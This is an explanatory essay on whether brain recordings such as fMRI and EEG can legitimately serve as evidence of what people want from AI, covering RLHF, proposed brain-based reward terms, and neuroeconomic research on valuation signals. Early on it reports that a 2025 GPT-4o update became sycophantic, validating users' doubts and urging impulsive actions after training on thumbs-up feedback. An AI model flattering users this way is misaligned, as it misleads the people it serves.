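# Are Brain Signals Legitimate Evidence of What a Person Wants from an AI?

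## What is being proposed, and which brain signals could be used?

Companies that build AI systems try to fit them to human preferences, which they learn from what people choose and what people say. Some neuroscientists and AI researchers propose using neural signals as a third source. These are measurements of activity in a person's nervous system, such as a brain scan or a recording from the scalp. The proposal is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. It draws on neuroeconomics, the study of how brains weigh options. Neuroeconomists have found activity that rises and falls with how much a person values an option, most often in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), at the front of the brain, and in the ventral striatum, deep inside it. They call this activity a valuation signal.

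### How AI models learn preferences now

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides into three stages. The developer first trains a language model on examples of good answers. People then compare or rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they prefer. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty if it drifts too far from an earlier version of itself.

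In the most common form of reward model, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a two-point gap gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores until these chances match the recorded comparisons as closely as possible. At this stage, the AI learns what people want only through those comparisons.

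The comparisons have well-known faults. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey written for statisticians, describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and inconsistent between raters. A comparison may also hide how strong a preference is, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes. A rater who slightly prefers A and a rater who finds B appalling both record only a preference for A. People judge in haste and reward flattery. Paid raters often answer what is in effect a hypothetical question, since they will never have to act on the advice they are judging. Asking people directly what they want helps with some of these problems, but people misdescribe themselves, and some wants are hard to put into words.

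Developers have reduced their dependence on human raters without solving the problem. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives the example of Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which an AI model judges answers against written principles. Somebody still has to write the principles, and the judging model may add its own biases.

Flattery has already caused trouble in a widely used AI product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. Part of the cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said, in an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening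 Flattery*, that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### The writer and the flattering reply

Suppose a writer gives an AI a draft and asks for comments. The AI offers two replies, one that praises the draft warmly and one that explains why the second chapter drags. She enjoys the praise. When the AI asks what kind of comments she wants, she says she wants candour, but then she picks the flattering reply.

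Economists would say that her revealed preference, inferred from her choice, conflicts with her stated preference, inferred from what she says. A reward model fitted to her choice will score flattery above candour, and one fitted to her statement will do the reverse. If a device had also recorded her brain activity while she read, it might have picked up a strong valuation signal during the praise. That would only confirm that she enjoyed the praise, not that enjoyment is what she wants from a reader of her drafts. The device might instead have picked up signs of hesitation when she chose, and a developer could reasonably treat a hesitant choice as weaker evidence than a confident one.

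The recording is useful to the developer only if it has added value, meaning that it improves on what the choice and the statement already provide. If it helped to predict which reply she would be glad she got a month later, when an editor had the draft, it would have added value even if it contradicted her choice. If it only predicted her choice, the developer could have looked at which reply she clicked instead of paying for the device.

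### The proposals and the reasons for them

In the early 2020s, alignment researchers sketched several uses for brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that record neural activity and pass it to a computer. An AI might learn to imitate a person's brain recordings along with her words, and so come to think more as she does. A recording might show approval in more detail than a yes or no. It might also narrow down the set of values that could explain what a person says and does. All of these proposals drew on the idea that half an hour of answering questions yields far more data if a device records the brain at the same time. Even sympathetic researchers wondered whether this would work better than asking people to rate things from 1 to 10.

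In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists met for a two-hour workshop to map the options. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* lists six groups of ideas, among them BCIs that create a reward signal. In one version, much of humanity would wear cheap devices that measure well-being, and developers would use the results in AI training. In another, an AI would propose hypothetical actions and learn from people's neural responses in real time, which would also give it a continuous view of how each person reacts. The participants judged that the ideas with the greatest potential impact were the least feasible and the slowest to develop, and they worried that the hardware would arrive after the advanced AI it was supposed to help align. Small groups made these rankings quickly, so they are little more than informed guesses. One reader of the write-up asked whether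 a coarse signal of disgust or fear from a human is more trustworthy than another AI model's judgement, and thought existing methods could settle the question.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) make a more careful case in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. They expect brain data to help most where good labels are otherwise hard to get. Examples include moral judgements, skills people cannot explain (such as avoiding an accident while driving), and tasks where the developer cares more about the reasoning than the answer. Another example is inner states that may not match behaviour, such as intent, trust and sycophancy, and the writer's case belongs here. However, much of their discussion is about training an AI's internal workings to resemble brain activity, which is different from using the brain to score the AI's answers.

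Mineault and colleagues also argue that, before collecting neural data on a large scale, researchers should find a niche where it offers something that behavioural data does not. Either behaviour cannot provide the information, or neural data provides more information per dollar. The second looks hard to achieve, because crowdsourcing makes behavioural data cheap to collect. They cite estimates that speech carries about 39 bits per second and that a wide range of other behaviour carries at most around 10.

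Donoso, who works at the neurotechnology company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, makes the most ambitious proposal in a theoretical paper, *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Donoso writes A(t) for a person's observable actions over time and B(t) for the brain activity that produces them. Since all voluntary actions originate in the brain, A(t) is a part or projection of B(t). Text, clicks and ratings belong to A(t), so an AI trained on them learns only from the projection. A brain recording, B\*(t), approximates B(t) and could contain information about the person that their actions leave out.

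It is hard to dispute that the whole of a person's brain activity contains more information than her actions do. But a noisy, partial recording of that activity may not contain anything useful that her actions lack. For many purposes, a clearly typed sentence may reveal more about her brain than the recording does. Donoso rightly presents the point as a hypothesis.

Donoso then shows how a developer might use the recording. In the last stage of RLHF, the developer trains the model to maximise the average of

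r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π_ref(y|x) the probability that the earlier version gave it. The number β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. "Reinforcement learning from human brain", as Donoso calls the method, adds one term:

r(x, y) + α B(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

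Here B(x, y) is a number derived from a valuation signal, which is either measured while a person reads the answer or predicted by a model trained on earlier recordings. Prediction matters because the AI will produce vast numbers of answers that no one has read in a scanner.

The weight α deserves more attention than a technical setting usually gets, because whoever sets it decides how far a person's brain activity can override what she says. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward model uses the writer's statements to score the candid reply at 2 and the flattering one at 1, while the valuation signal is 1 for the candid reply and 3 for the flattering one. Ignoring the β term, the candid reply scores higher if α is below 0.5, and the flattering one scores higher if α is above it. The thumbs-up reward in GPT-4o was also an extra term that captured an immediate reaction, and it shifted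 the balance in a way its designers had not intended.

Donoso also mentions gentler uses. A signal of low confidence could reduce a rating's weight without reversing it, and a signal of surprise could mark an answer for closer human review. Either would suit the writer's case better than directly rewarding whatever pleases her.

Proponents also favor neural responses because they require no effort. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) concerns the brain's response to seeing a machine make a mistake. The response is involuntary, so a robot can learn from it without interrupting anybody's work. Donoso also sees some objectivity in signals that need no intention. But the fact that these responses are involuntary also counts against using them as evidence of what a person wants, because she can't endorse or withdraw a reflex as she can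 a rating.

### People who cannot speak or move

Some people, however, have lost the ability to type or talk. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for people with conditions such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. They may have clear preferences and an intact mind but be unable to tell an AI that its answer was wrong. The system infers satisfaction from electrical signals recorded at the scalp and asks an image generator to try again when the user seems dissatisfied.

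For this group, the alternative to a neural signal is silence or a slow and tiring way of communicating, so even a rather poor signal may be worth having. The signal also stands in for a statement the person would like to make, whereas in the writer's case it would be used against a statement she has made. The evidence is still indirect, because the experiment tested ten healthy people with an average age of 21.5 and could not show whether the method works in people with advanced ALS.

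### Which companies have a stake

AI companies have begun to invest in brain-computer interfaces. In January 2026, OpenAI joined the first funding round of Merge Labs, a start-up that wants to read from and eventually write to large parts of the brain. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) reports estimates of $250 million and $252 million for the round. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI describes these interfaces as a more direct way for people to express intent, and expects AI to interpret that intent from limited and noisy signals.

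Merge Labs' first line of research combines ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain, with proteins that would attach to neurons and make their activity easier to detect, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. The founders have not said how they would get the proteins into the brain, and they expect the work to take many years. Constantin's *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (2026) reports that another company, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound and without surgery.

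Conduit, another start-up, is training models to turn thoughts into text from recordings made outside the skull. Naomi Bashkansky, who left OpenAI for Conduit in July 2026, predicts in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026) that within a couple of years people will mainly talk to their AIs by thinking. She reports that the company's predictions improve linearly with the logarithm of the hours of data, so each equal gain requires multiplying the hours of data by the same factor.

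These companies mostly want to read instructions. If a user thinks "relabel this chart", they want to detect the command faster than she could type it. Detecting how much she likes the relabelled chart is a further step, but a short one, because a headband worn while working with an AI would record her reactions along with her commands. Charitable funding has gone more directly to alignment. Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* lists "brain-aligned AI models" among its focus areas, although the programme is changing direction and plans to support only a few projects in its third-quarter round.

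### What the recording methods measure

The choice of device matters a lot because no current method is precise, fast, cheap and free of surgery all at once. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) uses a scanner to track changes in blood flow and oxygen caused by neural activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull and, like fMRI, tracks blood oxygen. Implanted electrodes record electrical activity from the surface of the brain or inside the tissue. The comparison below largely follows Donoso, but the fMRI figures come from the workshop write-up.

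| Method | What it measures | Detail in space | Detail in time | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood flow and oxygen, across the whole brain | High, about 1 mm | Low, about 1 second, and the blood response itself lags by several seconds | In a scanner, with the person lying still |
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp, mainly from the cortex (the brain's outer layer) | Low | High, thousandths of a second | Laboratory, office or home, with a cap or headset |
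| fNIRS | Blood oxygen in the outermost cortex | Low to medium | Medium | Laboratory, office or home, with a wearable device |
| Implanted electrodes | Electrical activity close to the electrode | Very high, down to single neurons for electrodes inside the tissue | High | After brain surgery, so far mainly in patients |

As the table shows, the ventral striatum, a region of interest for valuation signals, lies too deep in the brain for fNIRS to measure, and EEG picks up little from it. fMRI covers both the striatum and the vmPFC, but people can't spend all day in a scanner while they use an AI. Donoso points out that adding EEG to a session in which raters already sit at a computer should raise the cost only slightly. But EEG measures mostly cortical activity, and results obtained with fMRI do not automatically carry over to it. Researchers are trying to predict fMRI activity from EEG, which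 might eventually narrow the gap between the two methods.

Implants give the clearest signal, but only from a small area. Surgeons usually place them in a single region, such as the motor cortex for a paralysed person who wants to move a cursor. As Core Memory notes, placing them deeper raises the risk of tissue damage, and scarring can weaken the signal over time. An electrode in the motor cortex can pick up an intended movement but is poorly placed to pick up how much the person values the result.

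Mineault and colleagues compared how quickly researchers have extracted information with each method. Implanted electrodes reached about 6.5 to 13 bits per second in tasks such as handwriting and speech, and fMRI reached about 7 when decoding text. EEG reached 1.31 in free spelling, and fNIRS reached 0.078. EEG has also reached almost 17 bits per second when people spelled by looking at flickering targets, but in that set-up the device in effect detects where they are looking. The tasks differ too much for a strict ranking, and none of them measured how much a person liked something, so a valuation signal could be easier or harder to read than speech.

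### What a decoder does

A raw recording is a set of changing voltages or blood-oxygen levels, and no one can tell by looking at it whether a person is satisfied. Researchers therefore use a decoder, a statistical model that turns neural signals into a label. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows the four steps in building one.

1. Record. Ten people wore a cap with 64 electrodes and looked at AI-generated images next to the prompts that had produced them, 130 per person. The researchers kept the two seconds of signal that ended 0.3 seconds before each person pressed a button, to keep out the brain activity that moves the finger.
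2. Label. With the button, the person marked the image as satisfying or unsatisfying. She then rated it again, and the researchers threw out trials where the two ratings disagreed.
3. Train. The researchers adjusted a model until its output matched the labels. They tried several kinds, including one that had already learned general patterns from a large collection of other people's EEG.
4. Test on unseen data. They then needed to know how often the decoder gives the right label for recordings that it did not meet in training. With equal numbers of satisfying and unsatisfying images, guessing gets half of them right, and a decoder has to beat that. Theirs did.

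The fourth step protects against a common failure, in which a flexible model memorises the quirks of the recordings it has seen, including measurement error (the part of a recording that does not come from the brain activity of interest). Such a model scores very well on those recordings and badly on new ones. Among unseen recordings, a new trial from the same person in the same session is a mild test, a new day is harder, and a new person is harder still, since brain recordings differ a good deal between individuals. A company that wanted to sell one headset to everybody would need a decoder that works on new people, or would have to calibrate the device for each customer.

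The second step limits what the first can achieve. In this experiment, as in many others, the labels are people's own ratings. The researchers also discarded the trials on which people wavered, which made the labels cleaner but removed the cases most like the writer's.

### Two senses of legitimacy

A developer who wants to use a brain signal must show that it has two kinds of legitimacy. Evidential legitimacy means that the signal is reliable information about what the person wants. Normative legitimacy means that it is permissible to collect the signal and to let it count for or against what the person says.

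Whether a brain signal is accurate is a separate question from whether anyone has the right to use it. An employer who hid an excellent decoder in the office headphones could learn exactly which tasks each worker dislikes, but would have no right to that information. A volunteer might understand a study, agree to every use of her data, and wear a headset whose decoder does no better than chance. She would not have been wronged, but a developer who trained an AI on the output would be training it on noise.

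Whether a brain signal is legitimate evidence also depends on the question it is used to answer. A decoder that reliably detects the writer's pleasure provides good evidence that she is pleased, but it might provide poor evidence of the kind of comments she wants. Better hardware would make the measurement of her pleasure more precise, but it would not turn it into a measurement of which comments she wants.

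A person can consent to one use of a brain recording and not to another. The writer might happily agree to a recording that helps the AI detect when she is confused, but object strongly to the developer using it to conclude that she does not really want candour. Donoso accepts that training on brain data would call for stronger consent procedures and for protection of freedom of thought, because the data can precede a voluntary action and might predict it. Consent to the recording would not settle the question of α. Even if the writer agreed to wear the headset and the decoder measured her pleasure without error, she could still fairly complain that the AI no longer took account of what she asked for.

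## What does the brain's valuation signal measure?

A developer needs to know what a valuation signal measures before weighing it against a person's words. Neuroeconomists disagree about whether it represents value itself or something that usually accompanies value, such as attention.

### How researchers find the signal

Researchers begin with behaviour, because they need a number for how much each person values each item. The standard number in economics is willingness to pay, the most a person would give for the item. Asking people outright is unreliable, since they tend to overstate what they would pay when they don't have to buy anything. Many experiments instead use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction, which *Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) explains. A person bids for an item such as a chocolate bar, and a computer draws a random price. If her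 bid is at least as high as the price, she buys the bar at the drawn price. Otherwise she pays nothing and gets nothing. Her best strategy is to bid what the bar is worth to her. If it is worth $3 and she bids $4, she may end up paying $3.50 for it, and if she bids only $2, she may miss the chance to buy it for $2.50.

The researchers also scan her brain while she considers each item. For each small cube of brain tissue, they then fit a line:

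activity = b × value + error

Here value is her bid, and b is how much the activity changes with each extra dollar. In *Neural Substrates of Food Valuation and Its Relationship With BMI*, Merchant and colleagues (2020) estimated b for foods, averaged each person's values of b within regions such as the vmPFC, and tested whether the average across people differed from zero. If that average is reliably above zero, the region carries a valuation signal.

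A slope can be reliable even when a reading of a single item is too noisy to be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 0.1 units per dollar and that error typically shifts one reading by 0.5 units. The effect of an extra dollar is then too small to detect in one reading. Averaging 100 readings reduces the typical error to 0.05, which makes the slope clear. Published valuation signals in humans are mostly averages over many trials and many people, whereas an AI model would have to learn from one person's reaction to one reply.

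The method also determines what "value" means in these studies. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* notes that in economics, subjective value refers to what a person chooses, not to conscious pleasure. When researchers find a signal by matching brain activity to bids, that signal is evidence about willingness to pay, which may be a poor guide to the comments the writer wants.

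### Neurons that follow a monkey's taste in juice

The most direct evidence comes from single neurons in monkeys. In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes whose inner part overlaps with the vmPFC, while monkeys chose between amounts of different juices. Harvard University's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that generally prefers grape juice to apple but, when offered three units of apple or one of grape, may take the grape only half the time. One unit of grape is then worth three of apple to that monkey. Some neurons' firing tracked this value regardless of the type of juice, so they should fire about equally when the monkey chooses three units of apple or one of grape.

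Not every neuron in the area behaves this way. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022) describes three groups. Some neurons follow the value of one of the offers, some the value of the offer the monkey chooses, and some only which juice it chooses.

A neuron that fires more for grape than for apple might be responding to the taste. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, designed an experiment that separates taste from value. They offered monkeys pairs of drinks in varying amounts and looked for trades that left the animal indifferent. One monkey, for instance, would give up 0.5 ml of blackcurrant juice to get 0.3 ml of grape. From these trades the researchers drew indifference curves, lines that join all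 the pairs a monkey likes equally. A neuron that follows value should respond equally to every pair on one curve, even when the amounts of each drink differ widely, and its response should change steadily from one curve to the next.

Of 325 neurons that responded to the task, 139 (43%) passed this test when the monkey chose between a pair of drinks and nothing. Another 68 changed their firing along the curves as well as between them, so preference alone could not explain their activity. When both options contained drinks, 152 of 391 neurons (39%) passed. A decoder told pairs on different curves apart more than 80% of the time but did no better than chance with pairs on the same curve. The researchers had selected the neurons for showing this contrast, which makes the result less surprising, but decoding along a curve also stayed at chance when they included all the responses.

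Of the 139 neurons, 41 fired less for better drinks. An fMRI scanner cannot separate these neurons from those that fire more for better drinks, because each reading combines the activity of many neurons. The monkey results therefore support the human ones only indirectly. Seak, Volkmann and colleagues (2021) ran the closest human equivalent, *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*, scanning people as they chose between pairs of milkshakes. Activity in the striatum, the midbrain and the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex followed the indifference curves.

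### What the human scans have in common

Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, pooled 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants. Pooling helps because half of the studies had 17 participants or fewer. They counted how often different studies reported an effect within 10 mm of the same spot, but did not estimate how strong the signal is. Only the vmPFC and the front of the ventral striatum met all of their conditions. Activity there mostly rose with value, both when people were deciding and when they received the outcome. This held for money and for immediate rewards such as juice or music.

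The studies were far from unanimous. Among the 200 that reported activity rising with value, 42% reported it near the point of greatest agreement in the striatum, and 23.5% near the equivalent point in the vmPFC. The vmPFC figure was higher, at 48%, in the 27 studies that looked at the moment of decision. Bartra and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the variety of the experiments, the limited power of fMRI to detect effects, and the custom of reporting only the peaks of activity.

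The reviewed studies also provided little data on bad outcomes. Only ten reported more activity for small penalties than for large ones, so the signal may rise with rewards but not vary with the size of penalties. If so, a developer training an AI could use the signal to tell a good reply from an excellent one, but not a poor reply from an appalling one. This would be a serious problem because developers most need to catch the appalling replies.

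Newton-Fenner and colleagues object that Bartra and colleagues searched too broadly by looking for studies of "reward", since receiving a reward involves pleasure and positive feedback as well as value. They restricted their own analysis to 24 studies that used the auction, with 731 participants. They again found the vmPFC and ventral striatum, along with parts of the right frontal lobe and the right anterior insula, a region that also responds strongly to losses. Another meta-analysis, by Clithero and Rangel, also points to a core valuation system, according to *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. The location of the signal is therefore fairly well established, at least for people evaluating snacks, money and gambles in a scanner.

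### One scale for unlike goods

If the same regions respond to money, juice and music, the brain may convert them all to one scale to compare them. Neuroeconomists call this the common-currency hypothesis. In a 2009 experiment, Chib and colleagues found that activity in a single region of the vmPFC followed willingness to pay for money, trinkets and snacks.

A common currency would be useful for ranking AI outputs. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt do not determine how a good joke ranks against a clear explanation of a tax form. A signal on a common scale could rank the two and show how far apart they are. Donoso's proposal to add the signal to the reward model's score requires something close to a common scale, because the sum makes sense only if a one-unit difference means the same thing for every answer.

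Finding that the brain responds to money and snacks in the same place does not show that it measures them in the same units. A stronger test is whether brain activity tracks how much of one good people will trade for another. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions the idea of a common currency, but it reports evidence that activity at the back of the vmPFC follows the rate at which people trade money for the sight of attractive faces. This supports a common currency better than a shared location does, but money and faces are very different from what people ask of an AI, such as jokes or help with tax forms.

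Even a perfect common currency would only allow comparisons within one person. If the scanner gives a reading of 2 for one rater and 1 for another, the difference may come from their blood vessels rather than from how much they liked the answer. Developers pool judgements from many raters, so they would have to decide how to convert one person's units into another's on grounds other than brain data.

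The signal for an option may also depend on the alternatives. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) cites a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz in which monkeys chose between rewards. Neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. If human signals work like this, a mediocre reply would score well whenever the developer showed it beside a bad one. However, Pastor-Bernier and colleagues found that 51 of their 152 preference-following neurons tracked the value of the chosen drinks regardless of the alternative, while 18 tracked the difference between the two options.

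### From activity back to value

In these experiments, researchers present things that people value more or less and measure the brain's response. A developer would have to do the reverse and infer from a burst of activity that the person values the reply. This is called reverse inference, and the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack warned of its weakness in 2006. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a 2025 primer, illustrates the problem with the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention, and an active amygdala therefore does not show that someone is afraid.

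Bayes' rule gives the size of the problem:

P(value | activity) = P(activity | value) × P(value) / P(activity)

In an invented example, the writer values 30 of 100 replies. Activity in the region rises for 24 of those 30 (80%), but also for 28 of the 70 she does not value (40%), because some of them surprise or alarm her. Activity therefore rises for 52 replies, and she values 24 of them, so the chance that she values a reply when activity rises is 24/52, or about 46%. That is higher than the 30% chance before the recording, so the signal carries some information, but a developer who treated every rise as approval would be wrong more than half the time.

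The result depends heavily on how often other things activate the region. If activity rose for only 7 of the 70 replies she does not value, the chance that she values a reply when activity rises would be 24/31, or about 77%. A more reliable response to value would help much less. If activity rose for all 30 replies she values but still rose for 28 of the others, the chance would be about 52%.

Bartra and colleagues cite an estimate by Ariely and Berns, who examined 1,351 brain-imaging studies, 68 of which involved reward. Finding activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, multiplied the odds that a study involved reward by nine. That raises the probability from about 5% to about 32%. It would raise an even chance to 90%. These figures describe whole studies, not moments in one person's day, so a developer could not simply apply them to readings from a headset.

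Context affects how safely we can infer value from brain activity. *When fixing problems kills personal development* argues that Poldrack's criticism led some researchers to reject every reverse inference, and that this is too pessimistic. If a person is choosing between two replies, value is already a likely explanation of the activity, so the inference is much safer than it would be while she answers email. Bartra and colleagues take a similar view and think activity in a narrow part of the ventral striatum may justify the inference.

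### Attention, importance and confidence

The most troublesome alternative explanation is that the signal measures importance, which neuroscientists call salience. A large win and a large loss both matter to a person, so activity that follows importance rises for both and forms a U when plotted against value. Bartra and colleagues found signs of this pattern in the insula and in much of the striatum. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* measured value and importance separately in 18 people. Activity in the ventral striatum followed both. Activity in the vmPFC followed value, with no detectable effect of importance, although a sample of 18 could easily miss a modest one. An AI that learned from the striatum might therefore score a reply highly because it frightened the reader.

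Confidence is harder to separate from value in the vmPFC. In a 2013 experiment with 20 people, De Martino and colleagues found that activity there reflected both the comparison between values and how sure people were of their choice. Donoso's idea of discounting low-confidence ratings would make sense if the developer could measure confidence separately, but a weak vmPFC response could mean either that the writer dislikes the reply or that she is undecided.

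Attention is hard to separate from value. People attend more to things they value, and as Hayden and Niv point out, directing someone's attention to an item can also make her prefer it. A reply with a striking first line might produce a stronger signal than a better reply with a dull first line.

Activity in the vmPFC also changes when a person isn't valuing anything. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, combined 466 fMRI experiments and found that the central part of the region belongs to both the value network and the default mode network, which is more active when people are not concentrating on a task. The candid reply asks the writer to think hard about her second chapter, so activity in her vmPFC might fall because she is concentrating. A decoder that didn't account for this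 would classify the drop as dislike.

It is also unclear whether the signal appears when people haven't been asked to value anything. Newton-Fenner and colleagues cite several studies in which the signal tracked the value of objects while people judged something else about them. In one experiment they review, however, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum tracked value when people were deciding what to buy but not when they were making perceptual judgements. A developer who hopes to record people while they read an AI's answers would need to show that the signal also tracks value during reading.

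### Do neurons encode value at all?

Hayden and Niv go further and argue that the brain may not routinely compute value at all. They define value as a single number for each item, on a scale shared by all items, that exists before any comparison. People often don't need such a number to choose. Someone who is very thirsty will take an orange over a car without assigning a number to either. A person looking for a flat may compare rents first and consider the neighbourhood only if the rents are close. Such rules explain many of the inconsistencies in people's choices, including cases where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a pattern that no set of single numbers can produce.

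Much brain activity rises with value because researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with it. Hayden and Niv compare the brain to a swarm of bees choosing a site for a hive. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, and each scout checks only about three or four of them before advertising the site to the others. The scouts' signals correlate with the site's quality even though no bee has calculated that quality.

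Their alternative is that the brain learns directly what to do. For example, a learner might have four possible actions that earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. It can end up always choosing the third, so that its tendencies to choose the four actions have strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then earns as much juice as possible, but nobody could recover the actions' values from those strengths, because the first, second and fourth actions all have a strength of 0 despite earning different amounts. An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues is consistent with this account. People learned to pick the better of two rewarding options and, separately, the better of two punishing ones. They later tended to choose the better punishing option over the worse rewarding one, apparently because they had got used to picking it.

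This dispute affects how much brain signals can add to the evidence from choices. If the activity reflects only a tendency to choose one reply over another, it repeats what the click already shows. To show that a neuron tracks value and not preference, researchers would need cases where the two differ, and Hayden and Niv see no way to identify such cases while choices are the only measure of value. The same problem arises for the claim that the writer's brain values candour even though she clicked on flattery. Supporting that claim would require another measure of value, such as asking her a month later which reply she is glad she got.

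Hayden and Niv propose two tests of whether neurons encode value. Neurons that do should respond to two separate promises of 0.1 ml of juice as they do to one promise of 0.2 ml. Their response should also stay the same when an experimenter changes a preference for an item without changing what the item is worth, for example by showing the item repeatedly. Existing results on the second test look unfavourable to the idea that these neurons encode value, because activity in value regions changes when researchers shift preferences by such methods.

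The indifference-curve experiment answers part of this argument. A neuron that only detected grape or blackcurrant would not respond equally to differently composed pairs that the monkey likes equally. But the monkeys' choices defined value in the experiment, so it cannot separate value from preference.

Defenders of value coding also point to experiments that interfere with the brain. After the 2006 discovery, Padoa-Schioppa acknowledged in an account from WashU Medicine that value signals could guide behaviour other than choice. Researchers have since causally linked choices to the neurons that track the value of offers. Ballesta and colleagues report that weak electrical stimulation of a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex disrupts the comparison of values but leaves the offer values intact. This is hard to explain if the region plays no part in comparing options.

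Other interventions have had different results. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off the inner part of the region in rats made no difference to their choices. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals do not need the region for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced. They favour the view that it represents the structure of a task and helps to predict outcomes, including their value. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the results of damaging or inactivating the region as conflicting, and lists several other areas that also represent value. The debate continues, and *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a 2025 review, presents value coding as a theory of the region with a long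 record of evidence.

A developer could use a signal without knowing what the neurons encode, provided it kept predicting what people value. But it might predict value in the laboratory only because attention, confidence and value are correlated there. That correlation can fail for an AI's replies, because a useless reply can hold a person's attention and the reply they need can be dull.

### Seventy teams, one set of scans

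Researchers also differ in how they turn raw scans into results. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same fMRI data from 108 people who had made decisions about gambles. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, using its normal methods, and answer yes or no to each. No two teams analysed the data the same way.

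For one hypothesis, 84.3% of the teams said yes. For three others, 5.7% did. For the remaining five, between 21.4% and 37.1% said yes. Two of these five were about activity that rises with the size of a possible gain, which is the kind of relationship that defines a valuation signal. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, and the maximum possible is 50%.

Part of the disagreement came from how teams turned their activity maps into yes-or-no answers, since the maps were often similar even when the answers differed. But when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one threshold and one definition of each region to all the maps, the answers still varied about as much. Seven teams had maps for the gain hypotheses that showed the opposite pattern to the majority's. Four of those teams had failed to separate the effect of a larger gain from the effect of doing the task at all, during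 which activity in the value regions tends to fall. An AI trained on the output of an analysis with this error could learn to avoid what people like.

Combining the teams' maps gave a steadier result, with significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. Similarly, pooled studies agree on the vmPFC and ventral striatum much better than single studies do. This suggests running several analyses and distrusting any score that depends on one of them. Experts' intuition is a poor substitute, since researchers who bet on the outcome overestimated how many teams would report positive findings, even when they had analysed the data themselves.

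Later work still finds that results vary with the method of analysis. In *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) released the results of applying 24 typical methods to data from 1,080 people, and they describe the root causes of the variation as an open question. Their data come from simple movements, which are easier to define than value. Portable devices that use the light-based method have the same problem, according to *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (2025). A company that sold a headset would have to build one method of analysis into it, and the score that reached the reward model would depend partly on that choice.

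## How well do brain signals predict choices, compared with asking?

To measure what brain signals add, researchers have to predict the same choices twice, once from what the person has said and done, and once from that plus her brain activity. Few experiments have made this comparison. Most test only whether brain activity predicts choices better than guessing.

Most of these experiments also treat the choice as the right answer, so a signal that predicted the writer's click on the flattering reply would count as a success. Such experiments can show whether brain activity contains information about preferences, but they rarely show whether it could be used to correct a choice the person would regret.

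### Twenty goods in a scanner

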